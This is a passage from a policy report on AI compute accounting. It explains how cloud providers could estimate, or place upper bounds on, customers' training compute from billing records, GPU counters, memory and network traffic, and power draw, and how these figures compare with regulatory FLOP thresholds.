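The larger errors multiply. A provider that used the sparse speed for a customer with a third of its nodes idle would estimate three times the true figure. Errors can also cancel. For example, the sparse 16-bit speed is correct for a customer training in 8-bit. An estimate that agrees with a developer's report is therefore weak evidence that the provider chose the right terms.

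### What the records cannot show

*A Scaling Study for fMRI Foundation Models* (2026), which covers models trained on brain scans, reports that the project used 10,347 GPU-hours and compares the models using a separate count of operations. A provider with only billing records has the GPU-hours but not the operation count.

For most customers, a provider can rule out a 10^26 FLOP run on its cluster without assuming any utilization. A customer with 1,000 H100s for 90 days could perform at most 7.7 × 10^24 FLOP at the chips' 16-bit peak and 1.5 × 10^25 at the 8-bit peak, both far below 10^26. Heim and colleagues expect that only a small number of customers at any provider will have access to enough compute to train a leading model, and they see the theoretical estimate mainly as a way of finding those customers.

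Billing records are much less useful for deciding whether a given customer has crossed a compute threshold. If a customer rents 10,000 H100s for 30 days, it performs 2.1 × 10^24 FLOP at the 8% utilization of the brain-tissue models and 1.4 × 10^25 FLOP at the 56% utilization of the Deep Ignorance models. The invoice is the same in both cases, but only the second total exceeds a threshold of 10^25 FLOP. The upper figure could be nearly twice as high if the customer used 8-bit numbers, and the true figure would be close to zero if it left the chips switched on but idle.

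An invoice that is correct to the second still doesn't show which number format the customer used or how busy the chips were, so the provider can't fill this gap by improving its bookkeeping. The provider could ask the customer, but the estimate would then depend on the customer's own claims, which are what a regulator wanted to check.

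## Measuring compute on the hardware

Heim and colleagues describe an empirical estimate that replaces the assumed utilization with readings taken while the customer uses the machines. The readings can come from counters on the accelerators, traffic to and from their memory, the network, or power meters. Only the counters come close to measuring operations. The provider has to convert the other readings into operations, and the right conversion depends on what the customer is running.

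### Three figures called utilization

Standard monitoring tools report "GPU utilization", the share of the sampling interval during which the GPU was executing a kernel, a program that runs on the GPU (Enskat and Wiesner, 2026, *Evaluating MFU as a Proxy for GPU Power*). This measures only time, so a GPU that spends most of the interval waiting for data still counts as busy as long as a kernel is running.

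Hardware FLOP utilization is the number of operations the chip performed divided by the number it could have performed at its rated speed. Model FLOP utilization counts only the operations the model's design requires, so it leaves out repeated ones. When developers publish utilization for their training runs, they usually give model FLOP utilization.

Suppose an H100 works on a training run for a day. A kernel is running the whole time, so GPU utilization is 100%. The chip performs 35% of its 16-bit peak, or 3.0 × 10^19 FLOP. A quarter of those operations repeat earlier ones to save memory, so model FLOP utilization, which excludes these repeats, is 26%, or 2.2 × 10^19 FLOP. A provider that multiplied the 100% by the chip's rated speed would get 8.5 × 10^19 FLOP, almost three times what the chip performed.

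This mistake is easy to make. Heim and colleagues describe the empirical estimate as core utilization multiplied by the time in use and the peak capacity of each core, which is correct only if "core utilization" means a share of peak operations. In Enskat and Wiesner's measurements, GPU utilization on AMD's MI210 was 100% at every batch size (the number of text samples the chip processes at once), while model FLOP utilization rose from about 1% to 44%. On the NVIDIA chips, GPU utilization was already 40–55% at the smallest batch size, where the chips ran at less than 1% of peak operations.

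Compute accounting estimates the operations that the cluster performed, so it needs the hardware figure. According to *Verifying International Agreements on AI* (Baker, Kulp and colleagues, 2025), the hardware and model figures are normally the same for inference, because there is no reason for the software to repeat operations.

### Performance counters

A performance counter is a circuit on the chip that tallies events such as executed instructions. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (Ansari, 2026) lists counters on the H100 for FLOP, instructions, memory accesses and data sent between chips.

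The most direct method is to count the arithmetic instructions of each type and multiply each count by the number of operations that type performs. *Pagoda* (2025), a study of AI software on small devices, counts a separate addition or multiplication as one operation and a fused multiply-add, which does both in one step, as two. An instruction for tensor cores, the parts of the chip that multiply matrices, performs far more operations, such as 8,192 on NVIDIA's V100 from 2017. This number differs between chip generations, so the provider has to look it up for each.

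Instruction counts usually come from a profiler, a diagnostic tool that a user runs on one program at a time. Profilers slow the program down, so they are unsuitable for continuously monitoring thousands of chips. For Google's TPUs, the profiler's output includes the model's operations, but for GPUs the tool in *CCL-Bench 1.0* (2026) has to estimate them from the model's size and design.

Pedersen, Ahn and colleagues (2026), in *Instant GPU Efficiency Visibility at Fleet Scale*, describe a cheaper method that NVIDIA, their employer, uses on its own clusters. It relies on the fact that tensor cores do nearly all the arithmetic in AI work. Each of the H100's 132 processors can perform 4,096 operations per clock cycle on its tensor cores with 16-bit numbers, but only 256 on its ordinary cores with 32-bit numbers. One counter gives the share of cycles in which the tensor cores were active. The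 method also needs the clock speed, because the chip slows itself down to stay within its power and temperature limits:

Hardware FLOP utilization ≈ share of cycles with tensor cores active × (clock speed ÷ maximum clock speed)

During one long matrix multiplication, an H100's clock averaged 1,352 MHz, compared with a maximum of 1,830 MHz for its tensor cores. At that average speed, tensor cores active in 47% of cycles would give the 35% in the example.

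Pedersen and colleagues first tested the formula on 3,500 matrix multiplications of random size, 500 for each of seven combinations of chip and number format. They could calculate exactly how many operations each multiplication needed. The average error was between 0.6 and 3.5 percentage points of utilization, and the counter readings were generally too high. Much of the excess came from padding. The chip processes matrices in tiles of fixed size, and the software fills incomplete tiles with zeros. Padding added 2–5% to the operations on average for matrices with at least 4,096 rows and columns, but it could add more than 50% for those with fewer than 512. After a correction for padding, at least 95% of the estimates in every combination were within 2 points. A provider that wants to measure the compute the chip performed can skip this correction, since the chip does multiply the zeros.

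The second test was closer to a provider's situation. It covered 608 training jobs that an NVIDIA research group ran on 8 to 5,888 H100s in August and September 2025. It compared utilization measured by the counters with utilization reported by the training software. The averages were almost identical, at 25.0% and 25.1%, but the two figures for individual jobs differed by 6.2 percentage points on average, about a quarter of the average utilization, and their correlation was only 0.53.

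Some of the disagreement arose because the training software had used the wrong formula for the model's operations in 82 jobs. Without those jobs, the correlation was 0.78. In one of them, on 288 GPUs, the software's figure was 54% and the counters' was 26%. The right formula lowered the software's figure to 18%, much closer to the counters' figure. The two measurements agreed better on large jobs, which matter most for compute thresholds. For each job size of 768 GPUs or more, the average difference was at most about 4 points. The test had no independent measure of the true figure, and nobody outside the chipmaker took part.

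The formula also doesn't specify the number format, which determines the chip's peak. The tensor-core counter measures activity as a share of the peak but doesn't distinguish between formats, so a provider can't tell from it which peak applies. As with billing records, mistaking 8-bit work for 16-bit halves the estimate. Many training runs mix formats. For one run on 6,144 of NVIDIA's newer GB200 chips, Pedersen and colleagues calculated an average peak from the number of operations in each format, a breakdown that a provider wouldn't normally have. When the developers switched that run to 16-bit numbers only, measured utilization rose although the chips were performing about the same number of operations per second. A provider using one fixed peak would have wrongly recorded an increase in compute.

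Work on the ordinary cores isn't counted. This hardly matters for language models, where matrix multiplication accounts for more than 99% of operations, but a customer running a scientific simulation might appear to be using almost no compute.

To read the counters, a provider needs privileged software on the node, such as the hypervisor, and sometimes a tool from the chip maker. On bare metal, the customer has to allow a monitoring program. Ansari adds that chip makers designed the counters for debugging, not to resist tampering. *Hardware-Enabled Mechanisms for Verifying Responsible AI Development* (O'Gara, Kulp and colleagues, 2025) discusses hardware that could report compute use verifiably.

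### Memory traffic

An accelerator has to fetch the numbers it works on from its memory, and counters can record how many bytes it moves. To convert bytes into operations, the provider needs the workload's arithmetic intensity, which is the number of operations per byte moved:

Operations = bytes moved × arithmetic intensity

Multiplying two 1,000-by-1,000 matrices of 16-bit numbers takes 2 billion operations. The chip reads two matrices and writes one, 6 million bytes in total, so the intensity is about 333 operations per byte. When a language model answers a single user, the chip loads the model's weights for each token and uses each weight for one multiplication and one addition. Each 16-bit weight takes up two bytes, so the intensity is 1 operation per byte.

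The roofline model shows how intensity limits a chip's speed:

Highest possible speed = the lower of rated peak and (memory bandwidth × arithmetic intensity)

A chip that has a peak of 10^15 FLOP/s and can move 3 × 10^12 bytes per second can perform at most 3 × 10^12 FLOP/s, or 0.3% of its peak, at an intensity of 1 FLOP per byte. The limit rises in proportion to intensity until it reaches the peak at about 333 FLOP per byte, then stays level. On a graph, the slope and the level line look like a roof, which gives the roofline model its name.

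Memory traffic alone is therefore a poor measure of the number of operations. A chip that moves 10^12 bytes per second could be performing 10^12 FLOP/s or nearly 10^15. Intensity is hard to estimate even from the code, which a provider doesn't normally see. *Estimating GPU Roofline Arithmetic Intensity with Off-the-Shelf LLMs and Compiler Artifacts* (2026) tested GPT-5.6 with only the source code of GPU programs. The model's estimates were within a factor of 1.2 of the measured intensity in 5% to 21% of cases, depending on the version of the code.

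The readings are more useful for explaining a low operation count. If the tensor cores are rarely active and memory traffic is heavy, the chip was probably waiting for data, as often happens in inference. A provider needs the same access to the node for these readings as for the other counters.

### Traffic between chips and nodes

Accelerators working on the same task exchange data, so the provider can use network traffic to identify which ones are working together. Chips inside a node communicate over direct links, and the provider needs access to the node to measure the traffic on those links. Traffic between nodes passes through the provider's own network, so even on bare metal the provider can record how much data each node sends, where and when.

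A provider needs detailed knowledge of the workload to convert this traffic into a number of operations. In a simple form of distributed training, groups of chips each process their own share of the text and then exchange their adjustments to the weights. A provider could count the exchanges to find the number of training steps, and estimate the model's size from the amount of data in each exchange. But the number of operations in a step also depends on how many tokens the chips process between exchanges. For a model with 70 billion weights, 10,000 steps take 1.7 × 10^22 FLOP with 4 million tokens per step and 6.7 × 10^22 with 16 million. The network would carry the same amount of data in both cases.

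Work that stays within a node is invisible on the network, such as a small model answering questions on a single server.

### Power draw

Most data-center accelerators have a built-in power sensor. NVIDIA's documentation suggests an error of about ±5% for the sensors on its chips, according to *Measurement of Generative AI Workload Power Profiles* (2026). A provider can also meter the whole server from outside, which works on bare metal too. Enskat and Wiesner compared internal and external readings for two types of GPU and found that they rose and fell together almost perfectly, with a constant difference for the power drawn by the rest of the server.

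To estimate operations from power, Baker and colleagues multiply the power at each moment by the chip's energy efficiency, in operations per unit of energy, and add up the results over time. This would be simple if the efficiency were constant, but it changes with the workload for several reasons:

- A chip draws power even when it performs no operations. NVIDIA's L4, a small chip for inference, draws about 64 watts when idle and at most 72.
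- Moving data takes energy in addition to the arithmetic, so workloads with low arithmetic intensity use more energy per operation.
- A faster clock usually needs a higher voltage. Operations per second rise in proportion to clock speed, but power rises faster.

The energy per operation also depends on the number format and the values being processed. In *Can Power Draw Constrain Covert Compute?*, Kimpson, Baker and Graham (2026) conclude from measurements on A100s that power alone only weakly limits the possible number of operations.

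Enskat and Wiesner measured the size of the effect in almost 3,000 short training runs on six types of GPU, varying the AI model, number format, batch size and text length. On the A100, going from the smallest batch to the largest raised model FLOP utilization from 0.4% to 28%, a factor of 70, but raised power only from 189 to 307 watts. A provider that treated power as proportional to operations would conclude that the chip worked 62% as fast with the smallest batch as with the largest, when the true figure was 1.4%.

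Power and utilization are much more closely related within a narrower range of workloads. A straight line for each type of GPU predicted power from utilization with an average error of about 10%, and a separate line for each number format and batch size reduced the error to about 1%. A provider needs to estimate operations from power, and the errors are larger in that direction. On the A100, each extra percentage point of utilization added about 4.5 watts, so an 11% error at 307 watts corresponds to roughly 7.5 points, more than a quarter of the utilization itself. Using the more accurate lines requires knowing the number format and batch size, which a provider usually doesn't. The runs also used one GPU at a time, so they leave out the power chips use to communicate.

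*Empirically-Calibrated H100 Node Power Models* (2025) also predicts power from the number of operations. Its predictions for whole H100 servers had an average error of 11.5%, while estimates based on the maximum rated power were off by 27–37%.

Baker and colleagues suggest that if a provider doesn't know the workload, a power reading may only give a "menu of options", with one compute total if the chip was training in a certain configuration and another if it was running inference.

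### What providers collect

Heim and colleagues sorted the data available to providers into categories, four of which can help with compute accounting. The table gives their assessment in early 2024.

| Category | Examples | Did providers collect it? |
|---|---|---|
| Billing | Hardware requested, hours used | Yes |
| Cluster | Power, network traffic between nodes | Yes, for maintenance |
| Node | Core utilization, use of memory bandwidth | Some did, with existing tools |
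| Workload | Code, data, training settings | No |

The assessment draws partly on six interviews the researchers held with large and small providers between October 2023 and February 2024. The providers said they often already collected cluster and node data to understand customers' workloads and improve their services. Six firms are too few to show how common this was across the industry, and the tools have improved since.

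NVIDIA's DCGM software reads the counters on the company's chips across a data center. Pedersen and colleagues used DCGM readings taken every 30 seconds to calculate utilization. NVIDIA now shows the results to its researchers and uses them to find faults in large clusters. Before that, only about 20% of the workloads on the clusters they reviewed had reported their own utilization. Those workloads averaged about 20% utilization over two weeks, well below the 35–50% that NVIDIA considers healthy. Google logs the average power of each tray of TPUs every five minutes in a central database, according to *Life-Cycle Emissions of AI Hardware* (2025).

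Both companies were monitoring their own hardware and mostly their own software. A cloud provider can use the same tools where it has access to the node, but on bare metal it may have only power and network data.

### Combining the measurements

Consider a customer that rents 10,000 H100s for 30 days. The table shows how the possible total narrows as the provider learns more.

| What the provider knows | Possible total (FLOP) |
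|---|---|
| Billing records only | 0 to 5.1 × 10^25 |
| Counters show 35% of peak, format unknown | 9.0 × 10^24 to 1.8 × 10^25 |
| Counters show 35% of peak, format is 16-bit | About 9.0 × 10^24 |
| The same, with an error of 4 points either way | 7.9 × 10^24 to 1.0 × 10^25 |

The counters remove most of the uncertainty, but unless the provider knows the number format, it still can't tell whether the customer passed 10^25 FLOP. A profiler can count operations separately for each format, so a short profile of a few nodes might settle the question if the customer agreed to run it. Even then, the remaining margin of error extends almost exactly to the threshold.

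The provider can use network data to divide the total between groups of chips. If 8,000 of the chips exchange data constantly but never communicate with the other 2,000, and all are equally busy, the larger group performed about 7.2 × 10^24 FLOP. Power and memory traffic measurements help catch mistakes. If the counters showed only 5% of peak while the chips drew nearly their maximum power, heavy memory traffic could explain the difference. Without such traffic, the provider could reasonably suspect that the customer was using the ordinary cores or that the counter readings were wrong.

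Even a precise total includes operations that contributed nothing to a model, such as padding, repeated calculations and discarded runs. Pedersen and colleagues describe a model for generating images and video that was trained on 256 GB200s. The software reported a utilization of 26%, while the counters measured 34%. The software's formula had left out calculations that the chips repeated to save memory, and including them raised its figure to 33%. If the customer in the table repeated calculations to the same extent, only about 6.9 × 10^24 of its 9.0 × 10^24 FLOP would have been necessary for its models.

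Heim and colleagues describe empirical measurements as an upper bound on the compute a workload used. This holds only if the provider uses the correct peak throughput for the customer's number format.

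## Why a customer's total is an upper bound for any one workload

A provider may have a good estimate of the total compute a customer used without knowing how the customer divided it among workloads. That total is still an upper bound for any one workload, because no workload can use more compute than all of them combined. For this reason, Heim and colleagues consider compute accounting useful even when the provider doesn't classify workloads.

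### The argument

Suppose a customer ran n workloads on a cluster, and workload i used cᵢ operations. No workload can use a negative number of operations, and together they make up the total T:

c₁ + c₂ + … + cₙ = T, where every cᵢ ≥ 0

Any single workload's compute equals the customer's total, T, minus the compute used by all the others, so it is at most T. If T is below a threshold, so is the compute of every workload.

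T is an upper bound for each workload even if the workloads don't add up to T. Suppose a developer pre-trains a model with 6 × 10^24 FLOP and then makes two versions of it, using another 1 × 10^24 FLOP for each. The cluster performs 8 × 10^24 FLOP in total. Each finished version took 7 × 10^24 FLOP, and the two figures add up to 14 × 10^24 because both include the pre-training. Each is still below the cluster's total. The bound requires only that T include every operation used to make the model.

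A high total doesn't mean that any one workload was large. A total of 2.5 × 10^26 FLOP could be one training run, a hundred runs of 2.5 × 10^24 FLOP, or a year of answering users' questions with no training. The total does limit how many runs could have crossed a threshold. With 2.5 × 10^26 FLOP, a customer can have completed at most two runs of 10^26 FLOP. If the provider knew the number of workloads, it could also calculate a minimum size for the largest one, since at least one workload must be as large as the average, but it usually doesn't know that number.

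If a customer's total is below the threshold, the provider can rule out that any one workload crossed it. A total above the threshold means that a workload could have crossed it, which Heim and colleagues regard as possible grounds for a more detailed investigation.

### When the figure really is the whole

The arithmetic is correct, but it applies to a provider's records only if they cover everything that went into the model. The records may be incomplete in several ways.

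The provider's total for a customer may leave out some of the hardware the customer used. For example, a subsidiary may have its own account, or the provider may have lent machines without billing for them. Companies that train on their own hardware may have no invoices.

The workload may also have run partly on someone else's cluster, in which case the total limits only the part that ran on this one. How much this matters depends on the customer. Epoch AI, which researches AI computing power, reports that Microsoft owned the data centers OpenAI used for training, research and inference in 2024, so Microsoft's records would have covered nearly all of OpenAI's work. According to Tom's Hardware's *Anthropic’s IPO filing shows most of its compute goes to R&D*, the filing for Anthropic's planned stock market listing lists compute deals with Google, Amazon, Microsoft, SpaceXAI, Nscale and Lambda,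 among others. None of those companies could use its own total to rule out a large Anthropic training run, even if Anthropic weren't trying to hide one.

A third gap is that a run can span more than one reporting period. Epoch AI thinks the training of OpenAI's GPT-4.5 probably began in May and ended in September 2024. Avellar and Grunewald propose that cloud providers report each customer's compute twice a year. If those reports covered calendar half-years, they would have split that run in two, and each part could have been below a threshold that the whole run exceeded. A run of six months or less falls within two consecutive half-year reports, so a regulator can rule out a run of that length above the threshold if every such pair adds up to less than the threshold. To rule out longer runs, the regulator has to add up more reports, and if the threshold has no time limit, it needs the customer's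 whole history.

A law may count compute differently from the provider. Most differences leave the bound valid, because the law omits operations that the hardware performed, such as repeated calculations and evaluations, so the legal figure is smaller than the provider's total. The bound can fail when a law counts operations performed elsewhere. EU rules count the compute that generated a developer's private synthetic data, which would seem to include samples the developer bought from another company's model. Those operations ran on the other company's chips, so the provider's total for the developer would not include them.

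*Practical Principles for AI Cost and Compute Accounting* argues for counting even more of this outside compute: a developer who trains a model on the outputs of a stronger "teacher" model should also count the teacher's training. It gives the example of DeepSeek-V3, whose widely quoted $6 million budget excludes the training of DeepSeek-R1, from which V3 partly learned. If lawmakers adopted this principle, a provider could see 10^24 FLOP on its cluster while the total counted for the model under the law was many times higher. The developer might not know that total either, since buyers of answers from a closed model often can't tell how much compute the answers took.

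Finally, a model may start from weights that someone else trained, and the customer's total leaves out that earlier training. If a customer downloads Llama 3.1 405B, which took 3.8 × 10^25 FLOP to train, and uses another 10^24 FLOP to improve it, the provider sees only the 10^24. A complete count would involve records that cloud providers don't have. *Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees for AI Compute* (2025) proposes processors that would keep a verifiable record of what AI chips do. Each intermediate result would have a receipt for the operations that produced it, and an auditor could follow the receipts back to the random numbers from which training started.

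Lawmakers have mostly set separate tests for people who build on existing models, which makes this last gap less important. The European Commission's indicative threshold is a third of the original model's training compute, or about 1.3 × 10^25 FLOP for Llama 3.1 405B. A customer whose total is lower can't have made a change that large, so the upper-bound argument still applies. A California bill that the governor vetoed in 2024 also had a secondary threshold for further training of a model it already covered. *Practical Principles* would not count the compute used to train existing open models, except possibly those that the developer itself released shortly before, for instance within six months. Without the exception, a developer could publish a half-finished model and then continue training it with the count reset to zero.

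### A bound needs the peak, not the average

The figure must also not be lower than the customer's actual use. Heim and colleagues say that the theoretical approach is useful mainly for setting an upper limit on a customer's compute budget, but they calculate the theoretical figure with an assumed average utilization. Customers who keep their chips busier than that average will exceed the figure, so it is an estimate rather than an upper limit. The 2024 paper leaves this distinction implicit.

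For a true upper bound, the provider has to assume 100% utilization for the whole period, at the rated peak of the fastest number format the customer could have used. No software can exceed that peak by much. The H100's rated 989 trillion FLOP/s is the speed of its tensor cores when all of them are active in every clock cycle at maximum clock speed, and the chip's ordinary cores could add about 6% if they also ran at full speed. The bound should exclude the doubled speeds that manufacturers quote for sparsity, because the chip reaches them by skipping operations.

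Consider two customers who rent H100s for a full year, or 31,536,000 seconds, and a threshold of 10^26 FLOP.

| Total for one year (FLOP) | 3,000 H100s | 8,000 H100s |
|---|---|---|
| 16-bit peak | 9.4 × 10^25 | 2.5 × 10^26 |
| 8-bit peak | 1.9 × 10^26 | 5.0 × 10^26 |
| 40% of 16-bit peak | 3.7 × 10^25 | 1.0 × 10^26 |
| 40% of 8-bit peak | 7.5 × 10^25 | 2.0 × 10^26 |

With 3,000 chips and 16-bit numbers, the customer can't have completed a run of 10^26 FLOP that year. Adding 6% for the ordinary cores brings the total to 9.9 × 10^25, still just below the threshold. But at the 8-bit speed the same chips could perform 1.9 × 10^26 FLOP, so the provider can't rule out a run that reached the threshold. A run that continued into the next year could also reach it on day 391, even with 16-bit numbers.

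To cross the threshold with 8-bit numbers, the customer would have to average 53% of the 8-bit peak for twelve months without a pause. None of the published runs described earlier came near that over a whole rental. A provider could reasonably call a crossing very unlikely, but that would be a judgment about how well engineers can tune their software, not proof that the chips couldn't have done it.

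For the 8,000-chip customer, the estimate at 40% utilization is 9.98 × 10^25 FLOP, just under the threshold. A provider that treated this as an upper bound would conclude that the customer had stayed below the threshold, but at 41% utilization the customer would have crossed it. The estimate is 8.7 × 10^25 at the 35% utilization of Llama 3.1 405B and 1.4 × 10^26 at the 56% of the Deep Ignorance models. Only the two peak figures in the column could serve as upper bounds, and both are far above the threshold, so the provider can't rule out that the customer crossed it.

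Proposals differ on whether to use an estimate or an upper bound. Avellar and Grunewald's audits would estimate compute from measured utilization where providers have it. Otherwise, providers could apply a default utilization to the hours they billed, or infer the compute from power consumption. *What does it take to catch a Chinchilla?* (2023), a plan for detecting forbidden training runs by inspecting a sample of chips, assumes that the developer uses every operation its chips can perform and loses nothing by spreading the work over many of them. This gives an upper bound, which is the cautious choice for checking whether someone might have broken a rule.

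The same paper argues for tolerating some error. More compute improves a model's performance only slowly, so missing a run that exceeds the limit by less than a factor of two may have limited consequences. On that view, a regulator could accept the 16-bit peak as a working limit, since the most a 3,000-chip customer could perform unnoticed is 1.9 × 10^26 FLOP, slightly less than twice the threshold. However, this argument is about the model's capability, and a developer who must report a run of 10^26 FLOP to the government must also report one of 1.9 × 10^26 FLOP.

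The 16-bit limit also becomes riskier with newer chips. On an accelerator with a 4-bit mode, the fastest speed may be at least four times the 16-bit speed. A provider could assume that customers don't do most of their training with 4-bit numbers and leave them out of the calculation, but it would have to revisit that assumption as training methods change. In *Final training runs account for a minority of R&D compute spending*, Denain and Wu (2026) assumed 16-bit speeds for models from two Chinese developers, but had to make an exception for MiniMax-M2, whose developer stated that it had trained the model with 8-bit numbers. They used an 8-bit peak of 1,513 trillion FLOP/s, which is lower than NVIDIA's figure for the H100. Even at that speed, 3,000 chips could perform 1.4 × 10^26 FLOP in a year.

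Hardware measurements can lower the bound if the provider allows for errors. Suppose counters show that the 8,000 chips averaged 30% of their 16-bit peak, or 7.5 × 10^25 FLOP in total. The customer can have crossed the threshold only if the reading was at least ten percentage points too low. In NVIDIA's tests on large jobs, the counters and the training software differed by at most about four points on average, so a ten-point error over thousands of chips and a whole year would be surprising. But if the customer used 8-bit numbers, the same 30% would mean 1.5 × 10^26 FLOP.

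### How loose the bound is

A customer's total compute is most useful as an upper bound on a training run when that run used nearly all of the total. Published figures suggest that large developers don't concentrate their compute in one run this way, so the bound is probably loose for them.

The best evidence is Epoch AI's breakdown of OpenAI's 2024 compute spending, based on press reports of documents that OpenAI showed to investors. The documents listed $3 billion for training, $1.8 billion for inference and $1 billion for research. The research figure was one year's share of a cost spread over several years. Epoch AI assumed two years, so it counted $2 billion for 2024. That makes the total $6.8 billion, of which $5 billion was for research and development (R&D).

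Epoch AI then estimated the cost of the final training runs, which directly produced the released models. For GPT-4.5, it combined the likely size of the cluster, the length of the run and the price of renting an H100. For most other models, it converted an estimate of the number of operations into dollars. Denain and Wu put the total at about 10% of R&D compute spending, or roughly $500 million. The other 90% went on experiments, synthetic data, models that OpenAI never released, and other research.

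The final training runs together made up about 7% of OpenAI's compute spending, and any single run made up less. Epoch AI estimates that GPT-4.5's run used 40,000 to 100,000 H100s for 90 to 165 days, at $1.50 to $3 per chip-hour. Values in the middle of each range give a cost of around $400 million, or about 6% of the total.

Denain and Wu warn that the difference between dollars and operations matters here. Researchers running experiments leave chips idle while they fix bugs or wait for the next job, so a dollar spent on experiments usually buys fewer operations than a dollar spent on a final run. Suppose every chip-hour cost the same, final runs reached 35% utilization, and everything else averaged 15%. The final runs would then account for 15% of the operations, and a perfectly measured total would be about seven times their combined operations.

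A provider with only billing records would get a much looser bound, because it would have to assume that all the chips ran at their peak all year. Its bound would be about 40 times the compute of the final runs at 16-bit speeds and 80 times at 8-bit speeds. The utilization figures in this example are assumptions, but any realistic choice leaves a large gap. Most of the gap exists because the customer did many other things with the chips and because the chips ran well below their rated speed.

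There are several breakdowns for other companies and later periods, though only two of them separate final runs from the rest.

| Company and period | R&D compute | Compute for serving customers | Final runs as share of R&D compute |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI, 2024 | $5 billion | $1.8 billion | 9.6% |
| MiniMax, October 2024 to September 2025 | $141 million | Not included | 22.6% |
| Z.ai, July 2024 to June 2025 | $216 million | Not included | 12.3% |
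| Anthropic, 2025 | $4.1 billion | $2.7 billion | Unknown |
| Anthropic, first half of 2026 | At least $5.9 billion | $2.4 billion | Unknown |

MiniMax and Z.ai, the two Chinese developers in Denain and Wu's study, disclosed their R&D compute spending when they listed on the Hong Kong stock exchange in January 2026. Final runs make up a larger share of that spending than at OpenAI, but R&D compute alone still cost more than four times as much as the final runs at MiniMax and eight times as much at Z.ai. The MiniMax figure is uncertain because about 40% of its estimated training cost comes from one video model, which could have cost anywhere from $5 million to $51 million. Without MiniMax's video models, the final runs' share falls to about 12%.

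Epoch AI derived the 2025 figures for Anthropic from press reports near the end of the year. The 2026 figures come from Tom's Hardware, which estimated some of them from the filing, and the R&D figure includes Anthropic's internal use of its models. The figures show that a provider's total for Anthropic would include much besides training, but they don't show how large the largest run was.

The investor documents behind the OpenAI breakdown date from September 2024, so the figures for the last quarter are projections. The $1.8 billion presumably excludes what Microsoft spent on running OpenAI's models in its own products. If Microsoft had prepared an account of compute by customer, it would probably have counted that work in its own total.

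### Inference and reinforcement learning

When a customer's products become popular, its total rises even if it trains nothing new. For example, a developer might use 2 × 10^25 FLOP a year to train models and 10^25 to serve them. Its total is 3 × 10^25, so the provider can rule out a training run of 10^26 FLOP. If use of its products grows eightfold, the total reaches 10^26, and the provider can no longer rule out such a run, even though the training hasn't changed.

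Something similar happened at OpenAI, on a much larger scale. According to Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Users explorer* (2026), OpenAI's computing power grew about fourfold in 2025. Inference took up roughly half of its compute that year, compared with about a quarter of its compute spending in 2024. (Where's Your Ed At's *OpenAI Losses Increased Nearly 8X in 2025, With Spending Hitting $34 Billion* suggests a smaller share. It cites documents showing that OpenAI paid Microsoft $10.6 billion for R&D and $6 billion for the cost of revenue, which is probably mostly inference, but these payments went to only one supplier.) OpenAI also released GPT-5 in 2025, which Epoch AI estimates took less training compute than GPT-4.5. Because the total grew while the largest training run probably didn't, the gap between them widened. Epoch AI expects training runs to grow again, which would narrow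 the gap.

Inference's share of a company's compute can fall. Anthropic spent 44% of its compute budget on serving customers in the first half of 2025 and at most 27% a year later, while its total compute spending almost quadrupled. Anthropic told investors that demand for its models exceeded its available compute, so the lower share partly reflects a shortage of chips. For a provider trying to rule out a large run, the growth in total spending matters more than how Anthropic divided it.

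Much of reinforcement learning looks like inference, because the model has to generate many answers for software to score, but all the operations used to generate them count toward the new model's training compute. A developer that moves chips from serving customers to reinforcement learning therefore increases its model's training compute without changing its own total, which makes the total a tighter upper bound. This effect was small in 2024. For OpenAI's first reasoning models, which were trained to work through a problem before answering, Epoch AI assumed that the extra training took between 1% and 30% of the compute used to train the underlying model.

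Reinforcement learning also lowers utilization, which loosens any bound based on the chips' peak speed. Denain and Wu assume 15% to 35% utilization for pre-training. For reinforcement learning, they give 5% to 20% in the main text and 1% to 10% in the appendix, and don't explain the difference. Suppose the customer with 8,000 H100s spends half the year on pre-training at 35% utilization and the other half on reinforcement learning at 10%. Even if all the compute goes into a single model, that model uses 5.6 × 10^25 FLOP, while the chips' 16-bit peak for the year is 2.5 × 10^26 FLOP, more than four times as high. If the customer had spent the whole year on pre-training at 35%, the peak would have been slightly less than three times the compute used.

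### Does it single out every large customer?

For the leading developers, a bound this loose only identifies them as big customers, which was already clear from the invoices. Epoch AI estimates that at the end of 2025 OpenAI was using chips equivalent to 1.7 million H100s, which could perform 10^26 operations in about 16 hours at their 16-bit peak. SpaceXAI, the smallest of the five developers in the same dataset, had the equivalent of 615,000 and would need less than two days. Any total that such a company is likely to reach in a year would be too high to rule out a run at the threshold.

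Heim and colleagues anticipate this objection. They say that any one provider will have few such customers, and that the workloads they have in mind cost tens to hundreds of millions of dollars or more. A regulator can ask those few companies what they are doing and rule out everyone else without questioning them.

The list of customers to follow up on is longer if the provider uses a strict bound instead of an estimate. Heim and colleagues' example of a customer able to reach 10^26 FLOP has 60,000 H100s for 90 days, which would cost about $260 million at $2 per chip-hour, the general price according to Epoch AI. Under a strict bound at the 8-bit peak, the provider can't rule out that a customer with 1,600 H100s for a year, at a cost of about $28 million, reached the same threshold. So a provider that wants to be certain has to follow up on customers with about a ninth of the chip-hours in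 the example. For the EU's threshold of 10^25 FLOP, the bound corresponds to 160 H100s for a year, or $2.8 million, and many companies that have never tried to build a leading model spend that much.

MiniMax, a medium-sized developer, rents all its R&D compute. At $2 an hour, the $141 million it spent would buy about 70 million chip-hours, or 2.5 × 10^26 FLOP at the 16-bit peak. If a single provider had supplied it all, that provider could not have ruled out a 10^26 FLOP run, so MiniMax would have been on the list. Yet at 25% utilization, the final runs for all of its released models together come to roughly 1.4 × 10^25 FLOP, about a seventh of 10^26.

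Being on the list isn't an accusation, and the provider or regulator can shorten the list, for example when the provider measures utilization or works out which part of the total went into training. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (2025) applies the same bound to whatever is left after such checks. In that paper, a data center operator first shows that most of its chips' time went to permitted work, then argues that the remaining operations are too few for a violation. Without such checks, a high total is poor evidence about a customer. The total still lets a provider dismiss most customers with almost no work, which a regulator with a small staff would need first.

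The list will grow if the threshold doesn't change. *Training Compute Thresholds* (2024) estimated that the compute for a 10^26 training run cost about $70 million, and noted that smaller companies will be able to cross a fixed threshold as compute gets cheaper. A customer's upper bound will cross it sooner, because the bound depends on what the customer's chips could do rather than on what the customer can afford to train. At peak 16-bit speed, performing 10^26 operations in a year takes about 3,200 H100s but only about 1,400 of the newer B300s.

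## Using the total to help classify workloads

A customer's total compute use can show that it might have run a large training job, but the provider has to classify the customer's workloads to find out whether it did. The provider can use the total before classification to pick out the few customers worth examining, and afterwards to work out how much compute it still can't explain.

### Choosing which customers to examine

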